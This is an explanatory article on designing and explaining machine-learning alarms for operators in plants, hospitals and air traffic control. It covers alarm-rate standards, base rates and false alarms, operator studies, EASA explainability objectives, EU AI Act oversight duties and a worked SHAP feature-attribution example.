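# Explaining AI alarms in safety-critical work: feature attribution, counterfactuals, uncertainty and the validated domain

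## What an AI alarm is and who has to answer it

An AI alarm is a signal that goes off when a machine-learning model's output crosses a threshold, and that a person has to respond to. The model has learned from past records which combinations of readings tended to come before trouble, and it turns the current readings into a score. The score may represent the risk that a hospital patient is deteriorating or that a chemical reactor is about to overheat. The operator is the person who receives the alarm and must decide what to do, whether a nurse, doctor, pilot, air traffic controller or member of a plant's control room staff. Operators have rarely built the model, and they may have only minutes, sometimes seconds, to decide whether to act. Explainable AI, the field that develops methods for showing why a model produced a given output, offers several kinds of information that could appear beside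 the alarm, and how useful each one is depends on what the alarm is for.

### Interruption, response, deadline

The process industries (chemicals, refining, power and the like) have two main standards for alarms. These are ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), usually cited as ISA-18.2, and IEC 62682, whose European edition is CENELEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2023). The international committee adapted the first edition of IEC 62682 from the American text, so the two agree on most points. The ISA definition, reproduced in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), describes an alarm as a sound or visible sign that indicates to the operator a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". exida's *Alarm Management* interprets this definition to exclude limits that trigger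 an automatic control action or merely write a line to a log, as well as messages meant for an engineer, a maintenance technician or a manager.

Most model outputs don't pass this test, and they don't need to. A forecast of tomorrow's production, for example, can stay on a dashboard until somebody wants it. Hollifield, a member of ISA's alarm management committee, writes in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* that the alarm system is an intentional interruption and that plants must reserve it for conditions in which the operator has to act to avoid a consequence. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin for people who run technical plant and buildings, counts an alarm with no required action as a nuisance alarm. By that definition, a team creates a nuisance alarm if it sets an alarm threshold on a risk score without deciding what the operator should do when the score crosses it.

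The process determines how long an operator has to answer an alarm. IEC 62682 calls this the "allowable response time", roughly the time the operator has to take corrective action before the consequence becomes unavoidable. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of the timescale. It reports an experiment in which 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, operated a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest of three scenarios, the cooling water supply to a heat exchanger failed, many alarms went off, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. Only a colleague out in the plant could fix the cooling system, so the right response from the control room was to hold the temperature down until the repair was finished.

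The operator has to fit five steps into such a window, according to Hollifield: detect the alarm, investigate the conditions behind it, decide on an action, take it, and watch the process to see whether it worked. Reading an explanation takes some of that time, so it is worthwhile only if it shortens the investigation by more than the reading time or improves the decision enough to justify the delay.

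### A visible reason and a hidden one

When a conventional threshold alarm sounds, the operator knows why at once, because the screen shows both the reading and the limit it crossed. The operator may still not know what caused the problem. Hollifield gives the example of a high-level alarm on a tank with three inlets and three outlets. Too much may be flowing in through one or more inlets, or too little may be flowing out, and the operator has to compare the trends of all six flows before choosing a remedy. Hollifield estimates that an operator might handle only a few such alarms in an hour. An alarm for a pump that has stopped when it should be running takes far less time, because the operator knows from the message to restart it or start the spare.

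An AI alarm hides the first part too. An invented example, a model that watches a chemical reactor for dangerous overheating, shows how. It has three inputs, each in standard deviations from its mean in the training data, so that 0 is the average reading and +2 is well above it. The model adds them up into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of overheating divided by the probability of no overheating:

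log-odds = −4 + 1.5 × temperature + 0.8 × pressure − 1.2 × coolant flow

The alarm goes off when the probability passes 0.5, which is the same as log-odds above 0. In the present (invented) case the temperature stands at +2.0, the pressure at +0.5 and the coolant flow at −1.5. This gives

−4 + 3.0 + 0.4 + 1.8 = 1.2

and a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or 0.77. The alarm sounds.

No single reading accounts for the risk score of 0.77. With the other two inputs at their averages, a temperature of +2.0 would give log-odds of −1 and a probability of 0.27; a coolant flow of −1.5 would give 0.10. If the plant had set its conventional alarms at three standard deviations, all of them would be silent. The model is useful because it can catch a dangerous combination of readings before any one instrument reaches its limit. For the same reason, "overheating risk 0.77" leaves the operator with more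 to find out than "pressure high". They have to work out which readings drove the score, what in the plant is causing those readings, and whether to believe the score at all.

### Most alarms for rare events are false

That last doubt is reasonable even when the model is good. Suppose a model scores 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1%) are true events. Its sensitivity, the share of true events that set off the alarm, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases that do not set it off, is 95%. These rates give the following counts.

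| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True event | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No event | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is 90 / 585, or 15.4%. Eleven of every thirteen alarms are false, so an operator who overrides one will usually be right. This happens even though the model is working properly, because harmless cases outnumber true events 99 to 1, and 5% of the harmless cases is more than 90% of the true events. The alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of an event from 1% to about 15%. The absence of an alarm is reassuring, since only 10 of the 9,415 cases without one are true events.

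Raising sensitivity would hardly help, since a model that caught all 100 events at the same specificity would have a positive predictive value of only 16.8%. Raising the original model's specificity to 99% instead would cut the false alarms to 99 and bring the positive predictive value to just under 48%. The base rate matters as much. In a setting where 10% of cases are true events, the original model would raise 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so two alarms in three would be true. Anyone who has to accept a model from a supplier therefore needs to know how common true events are at the site where it will run, as well as the sensitivity and specificity on the data sheet, to work out how often an alarm will be right.

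It also sets a standard for explanations, which should help the operator tell the 90 true alarms from the 495 false ones. An explanation that makes all 585 look equally well founded does not do this, however clear it is, and may do harm by leading people to dismiss a justified doubt.

These figures do not describe the invented reactor model. That model raises an alarm only when it predicts a probability above 0.5, so if its probabilities matched how often the predicted events occurred, more than half its alarms would be true. A model with the same threshold but a positive predictive value of 15.4% would be badly overstating its risks.

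### How many alarms a person can handle

The standards also measure the operator's burden by counting alarms. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives the figures and credits them to IEC, ISA and EEMUA, a British users' association with its own guide. The target is about one alarm per ten minutes per operator console; about two is sub-optimal and anything more is poor. The target is set there because an operator needs some ten minutes to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the process start to recover. Hollifield gives the same limits per day, with around 150 alarms likely to be acceptable and around 300 the "maximum manageable". The trade magazine Chemical Engineering puts the ceiling in all three documents at 12 an hour, which is also two per ten minutes. The sources agree on the numbers, but the IChemE document rates as sub-optimal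 what Hollifield calls manageable. The figures are long-run averages; ISA's text, as quoted in exida's *Evaluating Alarm System Performance in a Multi Operator Control Room*, applies them to a month of data for a single operator's span of control.

Control rooms have often missed them. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports an industry consortium's study of 37 consoles, which averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, with a median of 1.77. The study is more than a decade old, and plants have since done a lot of work on the problem, so it is better evidence of how easily alarms multiply than of present conditions.

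An acceptable average alarm rate can also hide alarm floods. By the IChemE Safety Centre's definition, a flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive within ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in flood. Hollifield describes a week that averages 138 alarms a day, well within the limit, but contains one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30. If an operator can deal with at most ten alarms in ten minutes, 182 of those 252 alarms probably went unanswered. Floods tend to come with plant upsets, when an AI alarm about the reactor would also be most likely to go off and the operator has the least time to read anything attached to it.

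Alarm fatigue develops gradually, as people hear too many alarms, many of them false or trivial, and stop responding to them. In 2009, two Washington Metro trains collided after a faulty track circuit failed to detect a stopped train. The control system had been generating roughly 8,000 alerts a week about faulty track circuits, including that one, and the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that this would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers.

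An AI alarm can stay within the rate limits and still wear operators down with false alarms. If the model in the base-rate calculation scored a plant once a minute, it would get through 10,000 cases in just under seven days and raise about 84 alarms a day. That is well below the daily limit of 150, but about 71 of the 84 would be false. In practice the alarms would come in clusters, because each minute's readings resemble the last. They would also count towards the same limit as the plant's conventional alarms. Designers can also use models to reduce the alarm load, and ABS, the American ship classification society, sees potential in AI that filters and prioritises existing alarms. Either way, whoever accepts an AI alarm ought to ask for both its expected count per shift and its positive predictive value, because neither figure implies the other.

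### Explanations for operators and for everybody else

Much of the literature on explainable AI is written for people other than the operator. A developer wants to know whether the model has learned a false sign of danger, such as a quirk of one old temperature sensor, and can spend weeks running thousands of cases and reading technical plots. An investigator has to reconstruct after an accident which readings the model received, which version of it was running and what the operator's screen showed, so their explanation depends more on good records than on good display design. The operator has one case, a deadline and other work waiting. exida's remark that an alarm has to address the operator, not the engineer, arguably applies to its explanation too. The next section discusses the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) definition of explainability, which starts from what the person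 receiving the information can use.

Explanations can also be global or local. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. For the invented reactor model, the formula is a complete global explanation: risk rises with temperature and pressure and falls with coolant flow, and one standard deviation of temperature has nearly twice the weight of one of pressure. A local explanation covers a single output, such as the 0.77 now on the screen, and here anyone can work it out from the formula by hand. A large neural network has no formula that a person could read, so both kinds of explanation are approximations that need testing.

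During an alarm, the operator mainly needs a local explanation. Global explanations belong in training, where there is time for them, and they can matter a great deal. For example, an operator who knows that the reactor model has only three inputs also knows that it cannot detect a failed stirrer until the temperature or pressure begins to change.

The reactor operator's screen could show four things beside the figure of 0.77. The first is reasons, given by a feature attribution, which divides the model's score among temperature, pressure and coolant flow. The second is changes that would have prevented the alarm, given by a counterfactual explanation, for example how much higher the coolant flow would have had to be. The third is confidence, shown as how often such a figure has proved right or as the outcomes the method cannot exclude at a chosen error rate. The fourth is domain status,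 meaning whether the case lies in the validated domain. This is the part of the written operating conditions (the operational design domain) for which test evidence shows that the model performs as required.

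## Working out what the operator needs to be told

A designer can put reasons, preventive changes, confidence and domain status on the screen, but an operator with a few minutes to spare can't study them all. To choose among them, the designer has to know what the operator is trying to find out. After an AI alarm, operators have about five questions, roughly in this order:

- Is it real?
- What is wrong?
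- How long have I got?
- What can I do?
- Can I rely on the model here?

In the invented reactor case, the screen shows an overheating risk of 0.77. The operator first checks whether the danger is real, for example by seeing whether a second thermometer agrees with the reading of +2.0. If it does, the operator then looks for the fault. Low coolant flow can come from a worn pump, a half-closed valve or a blocked pipe, and each needs a different repair. The time left determines whether the operator can send a colleague to look or has to cut the reactor's feed immediately.

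Operators often question the model itself last, when something doesn't fit. For example, the reactor may be starting up after maintenance, and the operator may wonder whether the training data contained any start-ups. The answer doesn't settle whether the alarm is real, because a model can be right by luck in untested conditions and can raise a false alarm in conditions where it usually does well.

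### From the task to the gaps

*Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) describes an information need as the gap between what a person knows and what they must know to reach a goal. According to this review of 48 articles, how urgent and detailed the need is depends on the context and on how much attention the user can spare.

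A task analysis can find these gaps. The analyst picks some past events, perhaps a plant's last ten upsets and last ten false alarms, and goes through each with the operators who dealt with it. For every step, the analyst writes down what the operator had to decide, which information they used, where they found it and how long that took. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021) lists methods including cognitive task analysis, which brings out the cues and judgements behind an expert's decisions, and contextual inquiry, in which the analyst watches people at their workplace and asks questions as they work. For the invented reactor, the result might look like this.

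| Step | Question | What the control room already provides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Is it real? | Trends of the three readings, a second thermometer | How often alarms with such a score prove true |
| Investigate | What is wrong? | Pump and valve status, spread over four screens | Which readings raised the score and what to check first |
| Decide | How long have I got? | Nothing; experienced operators estimate it | Minutes until action comes too late |
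| Decide, act | What can I do? | The emergency procedure, in a binder | The page of the procedure that fits this case |
| Any | Can I rely on the model here? | Nothing | Whether present conditions lie in the validated domain |

Methods from explainable AI can't fill all of these gaps. The reactor formula doesn't include time, so the operator can't learn how many minutes remain from any explanation of it. Somebody has to calculate that from the chemistry and the cooling capacity. The right page of the procedure comes from the plant's documents. A team that starts from the available methods and then designs the screen will probably leave both out.

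Kotriwala and colleagues argue that an explanation has to let the operator check the output and help them choose an action, often under considerable time pressure. It therefore matters how long the computer takes to produce the explanation and how long the person takes to understand it. In 2021 they knew of only one publication on explainable AI that had measured the time people needed. They presented these points as theses that still needed testing, and the studies that follow test some of them.

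### Is it real? Complaints about sepsis alerts

Hospitals have long experience with alerts that staff doubt. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Many hospitals use software that warns of it early, because delay leads to more deaths. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) cites an external validation of one widely used commercial model on 38,455 hospital stays, which found a positive predictive value of 12%. That is slightly lower than the 15.4% in the invented base-rate calculation.

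*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) reports what trainee doctors at an American-style academic health system thought of such an alert and an accompanying tool called the sepsis advisor. Of the 80 who answered, 42 (52.5%) found both unhelpful and 13 found both helpful. Overall, 41.3% found the advisor helpful, compared with 22.5% for the alert.

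Of the 67 trainees who found the alert, the advisor or both unhelpful, 74.6% said the tools often went off for patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and 67.2% said they went off too often. Similarly, 68.7% said the alert was redundant because patients with sepsis already had the right orders in place. About half disliked that it interrupted their work by appearing when they opened the patient's chart. These are opinions from one institution, and they don't show how the alert affected patients.

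Explaining the score would address only some of these complaints. A doctor who can see that the patient is well might accept a reason for the alert, or use it to dismiss the alert faster. A doctor who ordered antibiotics an hour ago has no use for the reason, and the remedy is to silence the alert once the orders exist. In the studies reviewed in *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (2025), staff valued predictions most when the patient's data were hard to read and when the alert came with specific interventions. Those interventions address the fourth question, "what can I do?", which a display of reasons alone does not answer.

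### What is wrong? Two studies with plant operators

The best field evidence from control rooms comes from EXPLAIN, a project that ran from 2022 to 2025, mainly in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) tested one of its prototypes on site in copper mining and paper making. Eight control-room operators used a version that forecast the result of copper flotation, the stage that separates copper mineral from ground rock. Six others used a version that forecast Kappa, a measure of pulp quality. Both versions used a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network for time series that also assigns a weight to each input.

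The operators saw the forecast, a view of the model's past precision, a matrix of the input weights (the feature importance) and, on demand, the trend of any sensor. The matrix led them to check the sensors with high weights first, but most did not understand it at first glance, and those who knew less about AI often took an important input to be a cause of the predicted change. Pulp operators could not see why Kappa should be important for forecasting Kappa. Kappa changes slowly, so its recent value is a good guide to its next one, but this does not tell an operator why the quality is dropping. The copper model also used inputs that do not correspond to anything in an operator's understanding of the process, such as the day of the month in coded form.

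Other misunderstandings could be more dangerous during an alarm. Most participants believed that the model itself adjusted the important inputs to improve the result, and a few thought it could act on the plant directly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people carried this belief over from the automatic controllers they already work with, and warn that it could make operators passive. Some participants also read the bands in the precision view as the limits within which the process should stay. Even after being corrected, participants generally did not use the bands to judge what they were seeing.

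The team concluded that feature importance alone was not enough. Operators normally plot several variables in one chart and look for patterns they know from experience, whereas the prototype made them find a sensor, remember its value and scroll to the next. One limitation of the study is that, for safety reasons, the operators worked on a separate system in a separate room. They also saw all the explanations at once when they compared them, so the results do not show which one helped most.

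Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, got a much warmer response to a similar kind of information. Also within EXPLAIN, they built a dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit of the Boxberg power plant in Germany. Its model is an autoencoder, a neural network that has learned to reproduce normal sensor data and therefore reproduces abnormal data badly. The size of the error gives an anomaly score. The dashboard offered five kinds of explanation for a high score:

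- similar anomalies from the past, in case somebody had already found their cause;
- a ring chart of how much each signal contributed to the error;
- the actual trend of a signal next to the trend the model expected;
- the conventional alarms from the same period;
- a short text that sums up the other four.

In September 2023 the team showed the dashboard to operators at the company's training centre and interviewed five of them, from trainees with a few months' experience to people who had worked there for decades, for about 15 minutes each. On a scale from 0 to 4, all five gave the signal contributions the highest rating, because these show where to send the field operator, the colleague who inspects the equipment. The comparison of actual and expected trends also scored well. The researchers had doubted whether the related alarms would add anything, since the control system already displays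 them, but the operators said that finding the relevant ones by hand takes time. The team added the text summary afterwards at the operators' suggestion, so nobody rated it.

One study found feature importance insufficient, while the other found signal contributions the most helpful item on the screen. The studies' methods account for part of the difference, since five people rating a dashboard after a presentation are likely to judge it more favourably than fourteen who have to work out a forecast with one. The two scores also measure different things. At Boxberg, a large contribution meant that a signal was far from where it should be, which is how operators already think about faults. In the copper and pulp models, a large weight meant that the model relied heavily on an input, even if that input's reading was normal.

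In the invented reactor, high temperature adds 3.0 to the log-odds and low coolant flow adds 1.8, so a ranked list would put temperature first. But if a failing pump is making the reactor hot, the temperature is a symptom, and the low coolant flow points to the cause. An operator who treats the top item as the fault will start in the wrong place.

None of the five Boxberg explanations covers how much time is left or whether the model has been shown to work in the present conditions, although the operators named start-ups and shutdowns as a source of anomalies. The operators also agreed that the AI should only alert and never intervene by itself, so protection depends partly on their judgement and the information behind it.

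### When an explanation is welcome

Even a good explanation can come at the wrong moment. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries whether they wanted explanations at all. In two of the earlier studies the paper cites, controllers had preferred the version without explanations. The eight controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system detects a conflict between two aircraft and proposes turning one and changing the other's altitude. The researchers then went through 11 goals a controller might have, such as checking safety or writing a report, and asked whether each would require an explanation.

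All eight controllers wanted an explanation for writing reports, and seven wanted one for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the system, and six to understand why it treated two similar conflicts differently, though two controllers said this mattered more after the operation than during it. Seven saw no need for an explanation when they already agreed with the system's proposal. Views differed on what would happen when they disagreed with it. One controller thought an explanation could completely change a decision, while another would reject the proposal and move on.

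These counts do not show which goals mattered most to the controllers. When the controllers ranked the goals by importance, ensuring safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5 out of 11, while reports and communication with supervisors came last, at 9.25 and 9.5. The differences across all 11 goals were not statistically significant (p = 0.098), which is unsurprising with eight people, and the study took place over a video call rather than in live traffic. Still, the pattern makes sense, since controllers have time to consider reasons when they write reports but very little when two aircraft are converging.

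For live work, the controllers suggested a "Why?" button that would bring up a short text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar screen. One said keywords would be enough, and several wanted to be able to switch explanations on and off. Detailed explanations could wait for the replay. One controller who wanted explanations on demand asked for them at least two to three minutes before the conflict alert.

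Operators who agree with the system will rarely press a button to see its reasons, and they will sometimes agree with it when it is wrong. A warning that the model is outside its validated domain therefore has to appear automatically, while the detailed reasons can stay behind the button.

### EASA's objectives for explanations in operation

Aviation has the most detailed official account of what an explanation should achieve. In the version that Fennedy and colleagues quote, EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results, with the appropriate level of detail and timing. The version that Theis and colleagues quoted in 2023 had only "understandable and relevant". The additions matter for alarms because an explanation that is correct but late, or too long to read, now fails the definition.

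EASA turns this into objectives in Issue 02 of its concept paper on Level 1 machine learning, which assists a person, and Level 2, which works with a person as a team. The objectives apply to the applicant (the company seeking approval), and EXP-10 to EXP-17 cover explanations for the end user.

Before any design work, the applicant should characterise the need for an explanation of each output that bears on the user's task (EXP-10). This need can differ between outputs. The explanation should also be clear and unambiguous in form (EXP-11), which EASA takes to mean that users perceive it correctly, understand it in the context of their task and can act on it. The misread precision bands in the EXPLAIN study would not meet EXP-11.

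Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the receiver can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. As examples of what it might contain, EASA lists the system's goal, the assumptions and context of its training, the weight of each factor, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-offs between safety and cost, and the sources of its data. An operator could not read all of that during an alarm, and some of it, such as the context of the system's training, is better taught in a classroom.

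Under EXP-13, the level of detail in an explanation should depend on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their general trust in the system. EASA notes that users who trust the system might accept less detail and sceptical ones might ask for more. A designer should be careful about basing detail on trust, since operators who trust a model too much would then get the least information for finding its mistakes. EXP-14 would let users set the level of detail themselves where the system allows customisation.

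EASA asks the applicant to define when the explanation will be available (EXP-15) and to make further detail available on request (EXP-16). It counts what users learn in training as "latent explainability", which they later use to work out why the system did something. Information should come before an action that affects the conduct of the flight. For instance, the crew should know before an AI system lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft performs and could startle them. But in a time-critical situation, EASA sees no need for or benefit from a real-time explanation, and the explanation can come afterwards.

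That can be reconciled with EASA's advice under EXP-13 to keep explanations concise when time is short, if time pressure is a matter of degree. A pilot with seconds to react needs an instruction, and the reasons can wait until the danger has passed. An operator with 18 minutes to keep a reactor from overheating, like the participants in the formaldehyde-plant experiment, has time to read a line or two of explanation at once and more on request.

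Under EXP-17, the applicant should ensure that the explanation is valid. EASA gives no means of compliance for this objective, although it may be the hardest of the eight to meet. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an explanation gives operators a basis for judging predictions when it features the variables operators consider essential, even if the model gave weight to others. Such an explanation would be persuasive but wrong, and it would hide the cases in which the model reached its score for a bad reason. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* recommends evaluating the model's performance and the accuracy of its explanations separately, because operators often don't distinguish the two. EXP-18 and EXP-19, which a later section discusses, cover what users should know and do when a case falls outside the operating conditions.

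### From guidance to binding rules

EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of objectives, neither definitive nor detailed. It followed the paper with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal still focuses on Level 1 and Level 2 systems and still includes explainability, alongside AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In Halldale's trade magazine article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the biggest change would be a single framework for trustworthy AI across all aviation sectors. The proposal takes the form of detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance, which gives it more weight than a concept paper.

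The proposal is not yet in force. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will then apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a new version of the concept paper, which adds other kinds of AI and Level 3, advanced automation. The EXP numbers are useful as a checklist, but they may change, so a contract signed now should spell out the requirements in words.

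EASA wrote the proposal in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets out the duties for high-risk AI systems. Two articles in that section are directly relevant to explanations. Under Article 13, the provider (the supplier) must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with clear instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, limitations, known risks and human oversight measures. Where applicable, the instructions must also include information that helps the deployer interpret the output.

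Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it runs. The design must enable them to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A detailed manual in the engineering office might meet much of Article 13, but under Article 14 an operator on a night shift has to be able to do these things with what is on the screen and what they remember from training.

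The dates for the Act's high-risk duties have changed. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported the Council's final approval of changes to the Act in June 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in electricity supply, and the later one to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The supplier should first settle the legal question of whether a particular alarm counts as high-risk.

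Neither EASA's objectives nor Articles 13 and 14 prescribe an explanation method. A supplier may use feature attributions, counterfactuals, similar past cases or a model simple enough to need none of these. The supplier has to show that the person who receives the output can interpret and act on it, so naming a well-known technique in the documentation is not evidence of compliance.

### Rewriting "the alarm shall be explainable"

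A purchaser can't test a requirement like "the alarm shall be explainable", because any display with a bar chart arguably meets it. The invented reactor alarm shows what could replace that requirement. Suppose the plant's engineers have worked out an allowable response time of ten minutes. Cutting the feed takes two minutes and the plant keeps three in reserve, which leaves the operator five to investigate and decide. The time limits in the table run from the moment the alarm sounds, and all figures are invented.

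| Requirement | Time limit | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows the contributions of the three readings as the model used them | 2 seconds | In 1,000 stored cases, the contributions and the constant −4 add up to the model's log-odds within 0.05 |
| The operator knows whether the case lies in the validated domain | 30 seconds | Correct in 27 of 30 simulator trials, without pressing a button |
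| The operator decides whether the alarm is true | 2 minutes | Accepts at least 18 of 20 true alarms and overrides at least 14 of 20 false ones |
| The operator names the equipment to check first | 3 minutes | Correct in 27 of 30 trials with a known fault |
| The operator states the time left and starts the right action | 5 minutes | Correct in 27 of 30 trials, with no action that the procedure forbids |

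The check on the contributions is the only one that concerns the software alone. It applies EXP-17 and is easy here because the formula is simple. The contributions must add up to the right total, but that isn't sufficient, because a faulty display could swap two of them and still pass. The testers should also compare each contribution with the value the formula gives.

The other four requirements concern what people do, and the choice of trials matters as much as the pass mark. Trials for the equipment check should include cases like this one, in which temperature contributes most to the score but a pump is at fault. Without them, a display that leads operators to mistake weights for causes could pass.

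The number of trials matters too. If operators name the right equipment only 70% of the time, they have a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten trials right, but less than a 1% chance of getting at least 27 out of 30. These figures assume independent trials, so 30 trials with two operators are weaker evidence than 30 trials with fifteen operators.

Accepting true alarms and overriding false ones need separate pass marks, because an operator who accepts everything would get a perfect score on the true ones. The plant should also work out the consequences of these marks in advance. If operators exactly met both marks on the 585 alarms of the base-rate calculation, they would act on 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 149 of the 495 false ones. About 35% of their interventions would then be justified, compared with 15.4% if they acted on every alarm. They would also dismiss nine true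 alarms, which a plant with an independent automatic shutdown may be able to tolerate. A plant without one should set the pass mark for true alarms higher.

Passing all five would show that operators do well enough with this display, but they might do equally well with the figure of 0.77 alone. To find out whether the explanation helps operators, a plant has to run the same trials without it, as a later section describes.

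## Showing which inputs raised the alarm: feature attribution

A feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. This is easy for the invented reactor alarm, because its formula is a sum and each term uses one reading. Few complex models work that way. In a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, the effect of a high temperature can depend on the coolant flow, so the method needs a rule for splitting their joint effect.

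### The Shapley value

The best-studied rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players whose usefulness depends on who else is in the team. Suppose the players join one at a time. A player's marginal contribution is the amount by which the winnings rise when that player joins, and it can differ with the order. The Shapley value is its average over all possible orders:

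φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of players, |S| is the number of players in a group S, and v(S) is what that group wins. The sum covers every group that does not contain player i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S join before player i. With three players, it is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one, and 1/3 for the group of the other two.

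*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, sets out the four conditions that lead to this formula. The values must add up to the total winnings. Interchangeable players must get equal values, and a player who never changes the result must get nothing. If one game combines two others, each player's values must combine in the same way. Shapley proved that only his formula meets all four conditions.

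### SHAP and the missing readings

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the formula to machine learning under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The inputs are the players, and the winnings are the output one would expect from the model given only some of the readings. For a single alarm, the calculation goes like this:

1. Work out the expected output for every group of readings, from none to all of them. With none, this is the baseline.
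2. For each reading, take every group that lacks it and find how much the output changes when the reading joins.
3. Average those changes with the Shapley weights.

The contributions always add up to the difference between the baseline and the score. Calculating them exactly soon takes a lot of computation, because each extra input doubles the number of groups. Three inputs give 8 groups, and twenty give more than a million. Kernel SHAP, which works with any kind of model, therefore samples groups and estimates the contributions by regression. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly.

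Most models can't run with a reading left blank, so each blank needs a substitute value. Independent filling draws this value from the training data without regard to the other readings. Conditional filling uses the value expected given the known readings. Suppose that in the reactor's training data temperature and pressure correlate at 0.9, while coolant flow varies independently of both. If the temperature is +2.0, the expected pressure is 0.9 × 2.0, or +1.8. The table gives the expected log-odds for all eight groups.

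| Known readings | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Temperature | −1.0 | 0.44 |
| Pressure | −3.6 | −2.925 |
| Flow | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Temperature and pressure | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Temperature and flow | 0.8 | 2.24 |
| Pressure and flow | −1.8 | −1.125 |
| All three | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With independent filling, temperature adds 3.0 to the score whichever group of readings it joins, so its contribution is 3.0. Coolant flow contributes 1.8 and pressure 0.4. The three contributions sum to 5.2, the difference between the baseline of −4 and the score of 1.2. For any linear formula like this one, each reading's contribution is its weight times its distance from its average.

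With conditional filling, temperature adds 4.44 to a group that lacks pressure, because it also raises the expected pressure, but only 2.325 to a group that already has pressure. The two cases have equal weight, so temperature's attribution is their average, 3.38. Pressure adds 1.075 when the temperature is unknown but subtracts 1.04 when it is known, because the pressure reading of +0.5 is far below the expected +1.8. Its average is 0.02. Flow's attribution is still 1.8, and the sum is again 5.2.

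### Two correct answers

Independent filling shows how the model uses each reading, while conditional filling shows what you can infer about the score from each reading, including through its links to other readings. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gave the choice its usual name and found uses for both methods. For applicants who want to know why a model made its prediction, independent filling was the better guide to changing that prediction. For a model that used only a few of many correlated biological measurements, conditional filling found more of the measurements that truly mattered.

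Both kinds of filling have drawbacks. Conditional filling can credit an input that the model ignores. If the reactor formula had no pressure term, pressure would still get 0.34 because it is correlated with temperature. Independent filling avoids this but creates combinations that seldom or never occur, such as a very hot reactor at average pressure. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plotted such points for two correlated inputs, and some lay well outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this a serious issue, and says the same about conditional filling's need for a further model of how the inputs depend on each other. It treats credit for an unused input as a matter of debate, since some researchers welcome it as a way to notice that a model relies on an undesirable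 proxy. The choice between the two fillings is still open, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both versions and compares the results.

An operator who sees a bar labelled "pressure" will probably assume it shows how much the pressure reading itself raised the score. Independent filling gives that value, 0.4. If the pressure gauge were wrong and the true reading were average, the log-odds would fall by 0.4, to 0.8, and the alarm would still sound. The 0.02 from conditional filling would make pressure look irrelevant, although it is the average of two large effects that nearly cancel. Conditional filling is better suited to estimating the risk when an instrument fails. If the thermometer failed, the entry of −1.125 for pressure and flow would give the best estimate from the remaining instruments, a risk of about 0.25.

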